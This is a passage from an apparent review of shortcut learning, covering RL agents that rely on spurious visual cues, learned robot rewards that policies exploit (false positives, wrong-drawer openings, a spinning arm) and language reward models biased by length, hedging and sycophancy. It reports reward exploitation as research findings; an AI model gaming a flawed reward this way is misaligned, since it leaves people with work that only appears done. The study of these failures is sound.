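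In some tests the experimenters also gave the target room's old colour to another room, so an agent looking for a bed might find green walls in the living room. Success fell further, and episodes became shorter. Hoftijzer and colleagues conjecture that the agent went straight to the room with the familiar colour and gave up when it didn't find the object, whereas without a decoy it kept exploring. Their example trajectories fit this explanation, but they don't report how often agents entered the decoy room. They also trained the agents on only 20 nearly identical houses, which favoured reliance on colour. Walls fill much more of the agent's view than a kettle does, so the result is what we would expect if agents favour the more available cue.

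*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found a similar pattern in a maze where the colour of a key and door indicated the door's position. All the agents were close to perfect in training. When the key and door were always grey, only the agent trained with the colours hidden did well.

### Game agents on easier games

These experiments used small networks and, in most cases, a deliberately planted cue. More recent evidence comes from standard agents on a standard benchmark. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 17 Atari games, overwriting each game's memory as it ran to make changes that should leave the game easier, or at least no harder. The agents had trained only on the original games, most for 200 million frames.

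Pong shows why such a test is useful. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's position indicates the ball's height well. In the modified game, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This doesn't make the opponent harder to beat, but its paddle no longer indicates where the ball is. An agent trained with PPO, the algorithm also used to train the simulated users, went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15.

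Delfosse and colleagues also tested people on 15 of the games. The players practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the modified version for 15 minutes. The table gives average scores for some of these games before and after the change. IMPALA is another reinforcement-learning algorithm, used here to train a larger network.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
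|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: player and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
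| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of them. Exceptions included a version of Asterix on which IMPALA's score rose from about 3,500 to 240,000.

The comparison between people and agents is uneven. People always played the modified game last, after half an hour of practice, and could keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents could not learn during the test. People were also often poor players to begin with, and at Breakout they scored far below even the weakened IMPALA agent. The paper gives the number of participants variously as 128, 134 and 160, with at least eight for each game. Still, the comparison shows that most of the changes did not make the games harder for people, so added difficulty is a poor explanation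 for the agents' collapse.

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. This is well supported for Pong, where the change to the game separates a known cue from the ball. The colour changes in Boxing and Breakout show that the agents depend on rendering, as the simulated users do. The conclusion is more doubtful for other games. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo earns points by punching monkeys as well as by reaching her joey. Removing the monkeys reduced the PPO agent's score from 13,525 to zero, but the agent may simply have learned to collect points from monkeys, which need not involve a misleading visual cue. Freeway agents that fail when the traffic stops may never have seen stationary cars, so they could be failing simply because the situation is unfamiliar.

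Results differed with the form of the input. A PPO agent that received separate image layers for different kinds of object scored 19 at ordinary Pong and 17 against the motionless opponent. Another that received a list of the objects' positions and properties scored 19 and −20 in the same two conditions. One possible reason is availability, since a list gives the opponent's vertical position as a single number, as easy to read as the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues did not test this, and the two agents also differed in their networks and in how long they trained.

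### What would count against this account

Availability is a testable explanation for a network's choice of feature only if researchers fix it beforehand. Otherwise, they can explain any result after the fact, for example by concluding that the background must have been more available because the network used it. Hermann and colleagues fixed availability by setting the size of a shape. Marty and colleagues measured it by training networks on each feature alone and recording how much data the networks needed to learn it. It would count against the explanation if networks regularly chose a feature that was harder to learn by such a measure and no more predictive.

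Networks sometimes use the harder feature. In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues added watermarks to the digits. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but a network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns to use them. With little data the networks used shape, and with enough data they switched to the watermarks. This is consistent with the account, because the harder feature was also more predictive. But it refutes the simpler idea that shortcuts are always easy features, and it means more data can make a network less robust.

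In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024), networks could use either a simple linear feature or a complicated nonlinear one. They used the linear feature when it lay in a direction of the input space that suited the architecture, but relied increasingly on the nonlinear one as that match got worse. A mathematically simple feature can therefore still be hard for a particular network to use. The training algorithm also affects which cue a network learns. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), networks trained with ordinary gradient descent learned digits better than those trained with Muon, a newer algorithm, when a misleading pixel was faint, but worse when the pixel was bright.

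A network can also learn a feature without using it. Harshay Shah and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, where either part was enough to classify the image. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the highest-ranked components of networks trained on this task and finds that they do attend to the photograph. If so, how easy a feature is to read may partly determine both whether a network learns it and whether, once learned, it affects the output.

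*Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks instead favour patterns that are frequent in their training data, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent. This would also fit Lim and colleagues' result about cues shared by most examples. Hermann and colleagues' shape experiment is harder to explain this way, because both shapes appeared in every image and only their sizes differed.

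The effect of network depth is unsettled. Hermann and colleagues found that deeper classifiers were more biased towards available features, while Song and colleagues found that adding linear layers to a policy in a simple control problem reduced its overfitting to irrelevant observations. The tasks and networks were too different for either result to refute the other. The simulated users' success with black on black is also hard to reconcile with the account.

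Most of the controlled evidence on availability comes from classifiers, which learn from a fixed set of examples. A reinforcement-learning agent influences its own training data because its actions determine what it sees next. Its skill may matter too, as *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports for agents that use software tools. An experimenter could test the account more directly in the houses of Hoftijzer and colleagues by separately varying how often wall colour matches the room and how much of each wall is painted, then checking whether the agents' reliance on colour changes as predicted.

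## Learned rewards that read the wrong part of the scene

The game agents and simulated users relied on the wrong features of the image while earning rewards that a programmer had written. When a network learns the reward from images or physical measurements, the reward itself can depend on the wrong features of its input, even before an agent is trained on it.

### A reward for hiding the goal

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, made reward learning about as easy as possible. They recorded an expert agent's moves and trained a network to predict the true reward of each move directly, without using human comparisons.

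In Michaud and colleagues' gridworld, an agent walks to a goal block that appears at random in the top left or bottom right of an 11 by 11 greyscale image. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The network receives the images from before and after a move. The program that computes the true reward finds the goal in the earlier image, because an agent standing on the goal hides it in the later one. A saliency map showed that the network's output depended almost entirely on the later image. The researchers guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which outputs 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is.

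They checked the guess with hand-made inputs. With the goal removed, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goals and the agent on one of them, it was close to 0 when it should have been 1. With many goals, it was well below 0, so each visible goal apparently lowers the output further. None of this affects predictions on the original task, because the agent can hide the goal there only by standing on it.

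Michaud and colleagues then trained similar networks to predict when a player scores in two Atari games, and blurred parts of the image to see which ones affected the predictions. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the ball's position mattered most. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display mattered most. Seaquest updates the display in the same step as the reward, so the network could use a change in the display to predict the reward. Breakout updates it one step later, which is too late to help. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Breakout network's predictions stayed the same, but the Seaquest network's became very noisy.

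They also trained policies on these rewards, with and without the display on screen. The table gives the true return each policy earned.

| Game | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

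With the score display removed, the Seaquest reward lost its main source of information, but the policy trained on it still earned 540, which is 24% less than before. The policy trained on the true reward lost 47%. In Breakout, the learned reward never used the display, but its policy still lost 37%. Evidently, either removing the display affects the policies too or the runs vary a lot, and the paper gives no measure of spread. We therefore can't attribute any of the drop in Seaquest to the reward's reliance on the score.

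### Why a wrong reward can train a good policy

Michaud and colleagues built a version of the gridworld with goals in both corners at once, where the learned reward's outputs were wrong. It returned about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. Policies trained on it still did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward.

This is possible because a policy depends only on how the available outcomes compare. Covering one of the two goals hides one block, which raises the output above what the agent gets anywhere else, so walking to a goal is still the best thing to do. In general, many different reward functions lead to the same best policy. Multiplying every reward by a positive number changes nothing. Neither does adding a constant to every step, if all episodes have the same length. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which replaces the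 reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ can be any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, the value of Φ that one step adds is the value that the next step subtracts. If Φ is zero at the end, the only term left is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The individual rewards may look nothing like the original ones, but they favour the same behaviour.

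A small error in the reward can also mislead the agent. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may be a tiny numerical change, but it sends the agent to the wrong state. The size of a reward model's errors is therefore a poor predictor of the harm they do. We also can't determine from a saliency map whether a policy will perform worse, because the map shows only which parts of the input affect the reward model's output.

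Michaud and colleagues describe how their learned gridworld reward would fail if the world contained an object that deletes every goal block when the agent touches it. The learned reward would favour going to that object, since no goal would be visible afterwards, while the true reward would be zero. They did not build this world, but the prediction follows from the rule they found. A wrong reward is harmless only as long as the agent cannot gain by producing the cue without doing the task.

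### High accuracy and bad behaviour

A good optimiser will tend to find such a way if there is one. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. The reward models received lists of positions, speeds and forces instead of images.

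Tien and colleagues recorded an expert policy while replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones, which gave 324 recordings ranging from excellent to useless. Comparing every recording with every other gave 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 preferences. They labeled each comparison using the true reward, so the labels contained no human error. They then fitted a reward model to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained a policy on its scores.

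| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

They call this reward misidentification, where the learned reward has a low test error but training on it produces a policy that does badly by the true reward. The problem was the learned reward, because reinforcement learning did find a policy that scored well on it. In Feeding, that policy scored 277 under the learned reward, while the much better policy trained on the true reward scored 124.

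In Feeding, let x be the spoon's position in centimeters along a line through the mouth, with 0 at the mouth and negative values in front of the face. Considering only distance, the true reward is −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward behaved more like x. The two are identical in front of the face, where −|x| = x, so both are higher for a spoon 5 cm away than for one 20 cm away. But at 10 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is −10 and the learned reward is +10, which is higher than the 0 it gives for delivering the food.

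The reward model had in effect learned that a spoon further along the line is better. This rule fits nearly all the recordings, because the robot almost always approached from the front. It also fits the test recordings, which came from the same source. The test recordings sample the places where the expert and its noisy copies went, but an optimiser searches for the places where the score is highest. Those lie past the mouth, where moving the spoon further still raises the score but no longer helps with the task.

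It is debatable whether this is strictly a shortcut, because the spoon's position does matter to the task and the network used it wrongly. For this reason, removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding. Reacher is a clearer case, because the arm's speed has no bearing on the true reward but correlated slightly with it in the recordings. The trained robot folded its arm and spun very fast. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved greatly.

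Better validation scores did not reliably lead to better behaviour. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded states, but further from it on the states that the trained policy visited. More data helped on some tasks. Success in Feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with the full set, while success in Itch Scratching never got above about 1%. In Half Cheetah, a running task whose true reward depends mostly on forward speed, the reward model trained on the full set correctly scored the better policy higher, so misidentification is not inevitable, at least when the true reward is simple.

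Whether a learned reward picks up the wrong cue depends partly on chance, as it did for the maze agents. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built gridworlds with planted cues. In one, the agent has to fetch a key, and most keys are yellow in training but can be any colour in the test. In another, the agent carries a glass of water whose ripples settle when the agent stops, which it does at the goal. Across five seeds, standard preference learning had an average return of 8.7 on one of the water tasks, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues found that the better methods did better because fewer of their runs ended up rewarding the cue.

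### Errors that need no shortcut

These reward models were small networks, each trained on a single task. Robotics researchers now want one reward model for many tasks, and they usually build it on a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text. The reward model takes a video of the robot and a written instruction, and returns a score. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 methods of this general kind in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*.

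Vision-language models make many mistakes when they grade robots. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on 2,831 robot episodes, each graded from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The most accurate, an 8-billion-parameter model that the team trained for this task, was off by 0.67 points on average. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 Google model built for reasoning about robots, was off by 0.91. When the task was to open a drawer, it gave 5 to a robot that left the drawer closed and 2 to one that opened it. It also gave 5 to a robot that was meant to put a toy monkey on a towel but still had the monkey hanging in its gripper.

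Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe these videos. For the closed drawer, it described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling the box along, though neither was clearly visible. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence. If so, a gripper approaching a handle would be a cue for success. But three chosen examples can't establish that, and the model also made the opposite mistake on the same task. The simplest explanation is that it failed to detect what happened.

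Distinguishing a perceptual error of this kind from a shortcut takes an experiment, because either could produce the same list of wrong scores. Errors caused by poor perception should shrink when the view gets clearer, and a single feature need not control them. If the model relies on a cue, changing that cue without changing the task should move the score in a known direction.

The distinction may matter less for the policy. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a vision-language model's scores received increasing predicted reward on a simulated assembly task but never succeeded. It had learned to exploit the model's false positives, whatever their cause.

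In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy did predict how well the resulting policy performed. Across three simulated tasks, accuracy on unseen episodes had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's success. On a real robot arm, using their own reward model raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a human gave the rewards and 45% when Gemini did. Two differences probably explain why Tien and colleagues found accuracy uninformative. Tien and colleagues compared models that were all very accurate, whereas Lee and colleagues compared models of widely varying quality, including half-trained ones. Lee and colleagues also improved an existing policy by adjusting only the random noise it starts from, which leaves the optimiser much less room to reach strange states than training a policy from scratch.

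### The same scene from another angle

The closest parallel to the simulated users would be a reward that changes with how a scene is drawn when nothing relevant to the task has changed. Several studies find this. *MARVL* (2026) switched the camera every five steps along one correct execution, and the raw score of a vision-language model fluctuated drastically. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, report that robot reward models can change their predictions when the viewpoint changes or objects block the view. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026), filming the same execution with a second camera changed the rewards of ReWiND, an existing reward model, by 18.5%, and those of the paper's own method by 3.2%.

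A change in the score does not necessarily matter, as the gridworld with two goals showed. When the camera zoomed in on one example, ReWiND's rewards changed by 42%, but they still rose during the episode, so a policy trained on them might have learned the task anyway. Checking whether the reward model still ranks good executions above bad ones is more informative than measuring how much its scores change.

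*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun et al., 2026) measured this on a mix of successful, partly successful and random executions of eight simulated tasks. It correlated each reward model's ranking of the executions with the ranking given by the simulator's own reward, where 1 means perfect agreement. A version of ReWiND trained on the tasks had a correlation of 0.53 in familiar scenes, which fell to 0.41 when the camera turned by 30 degrees and to 0.45 when the objects changed colour and size. The paper's own method, which tracks the movement of objects and scores it with a short program, did better throughout, but its correlation also fell, from 0.80 in familiar scenes to 0.67 with the turned camera and 0.53 with the changed objects.

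They then trained a real robot to open a box, with 30 minutes of practice per condition. With the camera moved by nearly 45 degrees, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 trials when trained with ReWiND's rewards and 15 of 20 when trained with theirs. With two new boxes, it never succeeded with ReWiND's rewards, but succeeded 18 and 17 times with theirs. The robot could therefore still learn the task from the new images, and ReWiND's rewards caused the failures.

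Xu and colleagues blame "visual overfitting", meaning that reward models memorise the look of their training scenes. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't identify any feature that ReWiND relied on. The new boxes differed in colour, texture and size, and a model can fail on an unfamiliar image without following a particular cue. As with the simulated users in scenes without a distractor, performance depends on appearance, but nobody has established why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has a design better suited to identifying such a feature. Its scenes contain two cubes that differ in both size and colour, and only size determines the reward.

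### Time and motion in place of progress

Learned rewards can rely on elapsed time as a cue because most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, in which later frames are always nearer completion. Many developers use this pattern to label frames automatically, for instance by training a model to score each frame by how much of the recording has passed. A common test checks whether the scores rise in the order of the frames, but Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time will pass.

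Liang and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of real robots, selecting cases where the usual signs of success don't match whether the robot succeeded. In some, the robot moves without having any effect, or puts the object in the wrong place. In others, it achieves the goal but the result is then undone, as when an object falls off a shelf. In still others, the camera misses the decisive moment. They tested 27 reward models. The best ones ranked complete executions well enough to choose between them, but their moment-to-moment scores followed how far along the execution was more closely than the actual state of the task. None signalled when the decisive view was missing.

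This comes close to meeting all four conditions for a shortcut. Time predicts success in the demonstrations but doesn't cause it, the scores follow time when the two diverge, and the frame-order test hides the problem. Xu and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced their scoring program with a neural network trained towards the same objective. The correlation between scores and elapsed time rose from 0.97 to 0.99, but the score for ranking good and bad executions fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

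Motion can also serve as a cue. *D&A* (2026) describes showing GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asking it to score, frame by frame, the robot's progress at unfolding the shirt. The model's written reasoning contained a small program that measured how much the pixels changed between consecutive frames and rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1, which rewards any movement. The rule is unusually easy to see because the model wrote it out, but this is a single example. The paper attributes this behavior to training on human feedback, which may make models reluctant to contradict a user's assumptions, but the example doesn't test that explanation.

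### The right action on the wrong object

The best evidence that learned rewards rely on a particular cue comes from cases where a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot instructed to put an onion in a pot puts an egg there instead. The two RoboReward models gave this 4 and 5 out of 5. Their training should have discouraged such scores, because it included successful videos that Lee and colleagues had paired with altered instructions the robot had not carried out.

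In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how training on such scores affects a policy. Their simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opens the upper one. Training it on scores from Robometer, a recent general-purpose reward model, raised success by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

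A developer would have seen nothing wrong, since success was going up. Robometer's accuracy also looked good, with an AUC of 0.85 for telling successes from failures. But most of those failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise, and they dominated the average. For telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, the AUC was only 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Luo and colleagues explain the simultaneous rise with a standard result. If training maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the ideal outcome is that

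new frequency of an execution ∝ old frequency × e^(score/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of everything it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all executions together 0.32, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. Suppose for simplicity that every execution scores exactly its group's average, and that β is 0.5. The formula then raises successes from 17% to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 23%. Both grow at the expense of the feeble attempts, even though the reward model slightly prefers success.

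A second task tested this explanation more strictly. The robot had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a decoy of nearly the same red. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube stood there. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that the policy would learn to stack whichever cube started in the favoured position. With the decoy in that position, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and with the cubes swapped, they fell from 18% to zero.

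Position is irrelevant to the instruction, yet swapping the cubes reversed the outcome, which shows that Robometer relied on position. Nobody has shown why. It would be a learned shortcut if that position had been correlated with success in Robometer's training data, but a cube there may just be easier for the camera to see. Poor perception seems to play some part, because when the decoy was blue, Robometer's scores depended more on which cube the robot had stacked than on the cube's position. The model may use position when it can hardly tell the colours apart, which would fit the account that models rely on some cues because they are easier to read.

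The drawer result is similarly ambiguous. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still scored openings of the middle drawer higher, so it was not using the word "upper". But the upper drawer was already partly open at the start, and pulling it further changes the image less than opening a closed drawer does.

Their remedy removes the cue without retraining the reward model. After each simulated execution, they put every object that the instruction does not name back where it started, re-render the images, and score the new images with Robometer. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, training on these scores eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the scene without moving anything back did not help. The method needs a simulator during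 training, but the resulting policies also worked better on a real robot arm, where the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer's ordinary scores in 24%, and those trained on the re-rendered scores in 11%.

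## Length, style and text cues in reward models for language and screens

Length, layout and tone can mislead a reward model that scores written answers, much as lighting and camera angle can mislead an agent that learns from rendered images. When people compare answers, the one they prefer is often longer or more neatly formatted, so a reward model trained on their choices may score those properties instead of the content. Length is the easiest of these cues to analyse because it can be counted.

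### What a length bonus does to a comparison

Suppose a reward model scores an answer as

r = quality + c × length,

where length is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) and c is a small positive number. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the reward margin:

r(A) − r(B) = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B).

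Let A be the correct answer, with a quality 1 point higher than B's, and let c be 0.01 per token. If the answers are equally long, the margin is 1 and A wins with probability 0.73. If B is 200 tokens longer, the length term subtracts 2 points, so the margin becomes −1 and A's probability falls to 0.27. If A is 200 tokens longer instead, its probability rises to 0.95. Adding 500 tokens to both answers does not change A's probability of winning.

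This resembles the simulated users' dependence on luminance ordering, but a length bonus depends on the size of the difference as well as its sign. A wrong answer that is 50 tokens longer reverses the order of the lengths but still loses, because the margin is 0.5. It wins only if it is more than 100 tokens longer.

The immunity to equal padding also depends on the bonus being proportional to length. If the bonus were the natural logarithm of length, the bonuses for answers of 100 and 300 tokens would differ by log 3, or 1.10. Adding 500 tokens to each answer would reduce that difference to 0.29.

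A reward model with an ordering shortcut would rely on how its inputs compare on some property, such as which answer is longer. Only an experiment that changes the inputs can reveal this. Bradley-Terry training teaches the model to rank answers by design, so the fact that it ranks them is not evidence of such a shortcut.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, likewise split the margin into a part from features that determine the preference and a part from features that merely accompany it. They describe how training can come to rely on the second part, either because preferred answers are longer on average or because differences in length correlate with differences in quality. Both are properties of the source of the comparisons, so collecting more from the same source does not remove the reliance. Their analysis covers a simplified form of direct preference optimization,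 a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Ye and colleagues apply the usual definition of a shortcut to reward models. They infer a shortcut when a model's ranking accuracy drops sharply on new data in which the spurious features no longer correlate with the preferred answer. The features that determine the true reward must have the same distribution as before; otherwise, the drop might only mean that the new questions are harder.

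### Five reward models and a padded answer

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for reliance on such cues. Four are recent and score at or near the top of RewardBench2, a benchmark of how accurately reward models rank answers. The fifth, from 2023, uses DeBERTa, an older language model.

To isolate the effect of length, the researchers used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A language model attempted each problem many times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with much more explanation but the same answer, for an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should choose the correct solution equally often whether it is the original or the longer version. The table shows how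 often each reward model chose the correct solution, and the last column gives the result after a correction that removes length from the reward model's internal activations.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
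| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones on these problems, since it performs at chance when the two are of similar length. But when the correct solution is longer, the model chooses it 84% of the time. A developer who had seen only the 84% result would think the model was good at mathematics.

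The newer models have the opposite bias, against long answers. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues find that such efforts can overcorrect. The AllenAI model loses 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution gets longer. Part of this drop may not be due to length bias, because the fairly small language model that wrote the longer versions may have introduced mistakes.

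Yet the scores of these same four models tend to rise with length on RewardBench2, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The two results are compatible, because the benchmark mixes answers to many questions without holding quality fixed, so the longer answers may simply be better. But the difference between the results means that a single constant c is too simple to describe these models, and that the sign of a length bias found on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

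### Hedging, position and style

Fein and colleagues next compared plain answers ("The answer is …") with hedged ones that began by admitting uncertainty. A reward model should prefer a hedged correct answer to a plain wrong one, though it can reasonably prefer the plain answer when both are correct. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. When both answers were wrong, the models usually preferred the plain one, although the hedged one was more appropriate. On one set of mathematics questions, the Skywork-Llama model chose the hedged wrong answer only 0.7% of the time.

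The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affects accuracy. As the correct option moved from A to D, the standard deviation of accuracy on mathematics questions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and 8 to 17 points for the newer models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the accuracy of most of the newer models varied by only 1 or 2 points. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, DeBERTa favoured the last one and the newer models favoured the first.

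The evidence on writing style is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of a particular language model, compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlations were only about 0.1, though some individual ones reached 0.2 to 0.4. They interpret this as a bias towards familiar styles. But all five reward models had their highest correlation with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and none of them is based on it. Text typical of that model may simply be better, and the experiment can't rule this out because it does not hold quality fixed.

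### Removing a direction

The correction in the table works on the reward model's activations, the list of numbers h that the network computes from a question and answer just before it produces a score. Fein and colleagues average h over the long correct solutions, average it over the short ones, and subtract. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that tracks verbosity. They then replace h with

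h − α(p·h)p,

where p·h measures how far the answer lies along that direction and α is the strength of the correction, usually 1. If h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the corrected activations are (0, 4).

In a typical reward model, the score is a weighted sum of these activations, r = w·h. The correction then changes the score by −α(p·h)(w·p), which is a fixed multiple of the answer's position along p. The method can therefore subtract a length bonus without retraining, but it can't separate a cue from a task feature that lies along the same direction.

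The correction works well for length and hedging. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The corrected models still preferred plain answers when they ranked the options correctly, and mostly preferred hedged answers when they ranked them incorrectly. Correcting for position in a multiple-choice list requires several directions instead of one, and the results are mixed. On the mathematics questions, DeBERTa's standard deviation fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while the smallest Skywork model's fell only from 17.2 to 16.0.

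The method largely fails for sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user suggests. When a user proposed a wrong answer to a question they could otherwise get right, the five reward models still preferred to agree 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement often removed useful agreement instead. On one benchmark, the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell only from 55% to 52%, while its agreement with correct suggestions, on questions it got wrong by itself, fell from 78% to 20%.

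A second test supports this division. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to use the activations to distinguish the two kinds of answer, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. For length in the AllenAI model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction carried nearly all of the information. In the smallest Skywork model, the AUC fell only to 0.770. For sycophancy, even the first classifier did poorly.

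Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with whether it got the question right. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Overall accuracy on RewardBench2 barely changed after the corrections for length, position and hedging, falling from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst.

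### What the comparisons teach

These tests show that reward models respond to cues, but not where the cues come from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for the source in the training comparisons. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in four reward models trained on the same public collection.

For each feature, they built 100 counterfactual pairs. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people also judged each pair, and they used the majority judgment.

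Reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The preference for lists is stronger but less worrying, because people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Showing that a strong preference is a fault therefore requires checking whether people share it.

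In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. These imbalances are modest, and Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify them. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated on average at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

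Some of this amplification may come from counting which answer scores higher, which ignores the size of the margin. A Bradley-Terry model that reproduced the 54.4% exactly would give jargon a margin of log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with jargon would score higher every time. This can't explain why the models' correlation has the opposite sign to people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that human judges notice features more easily in isolation than in ordinary text.

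Changing the comparisons changes the bias, which is the best evidence that they matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues added new pairs in which the rejected answer was rewritten to contain the feature, then continued training. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

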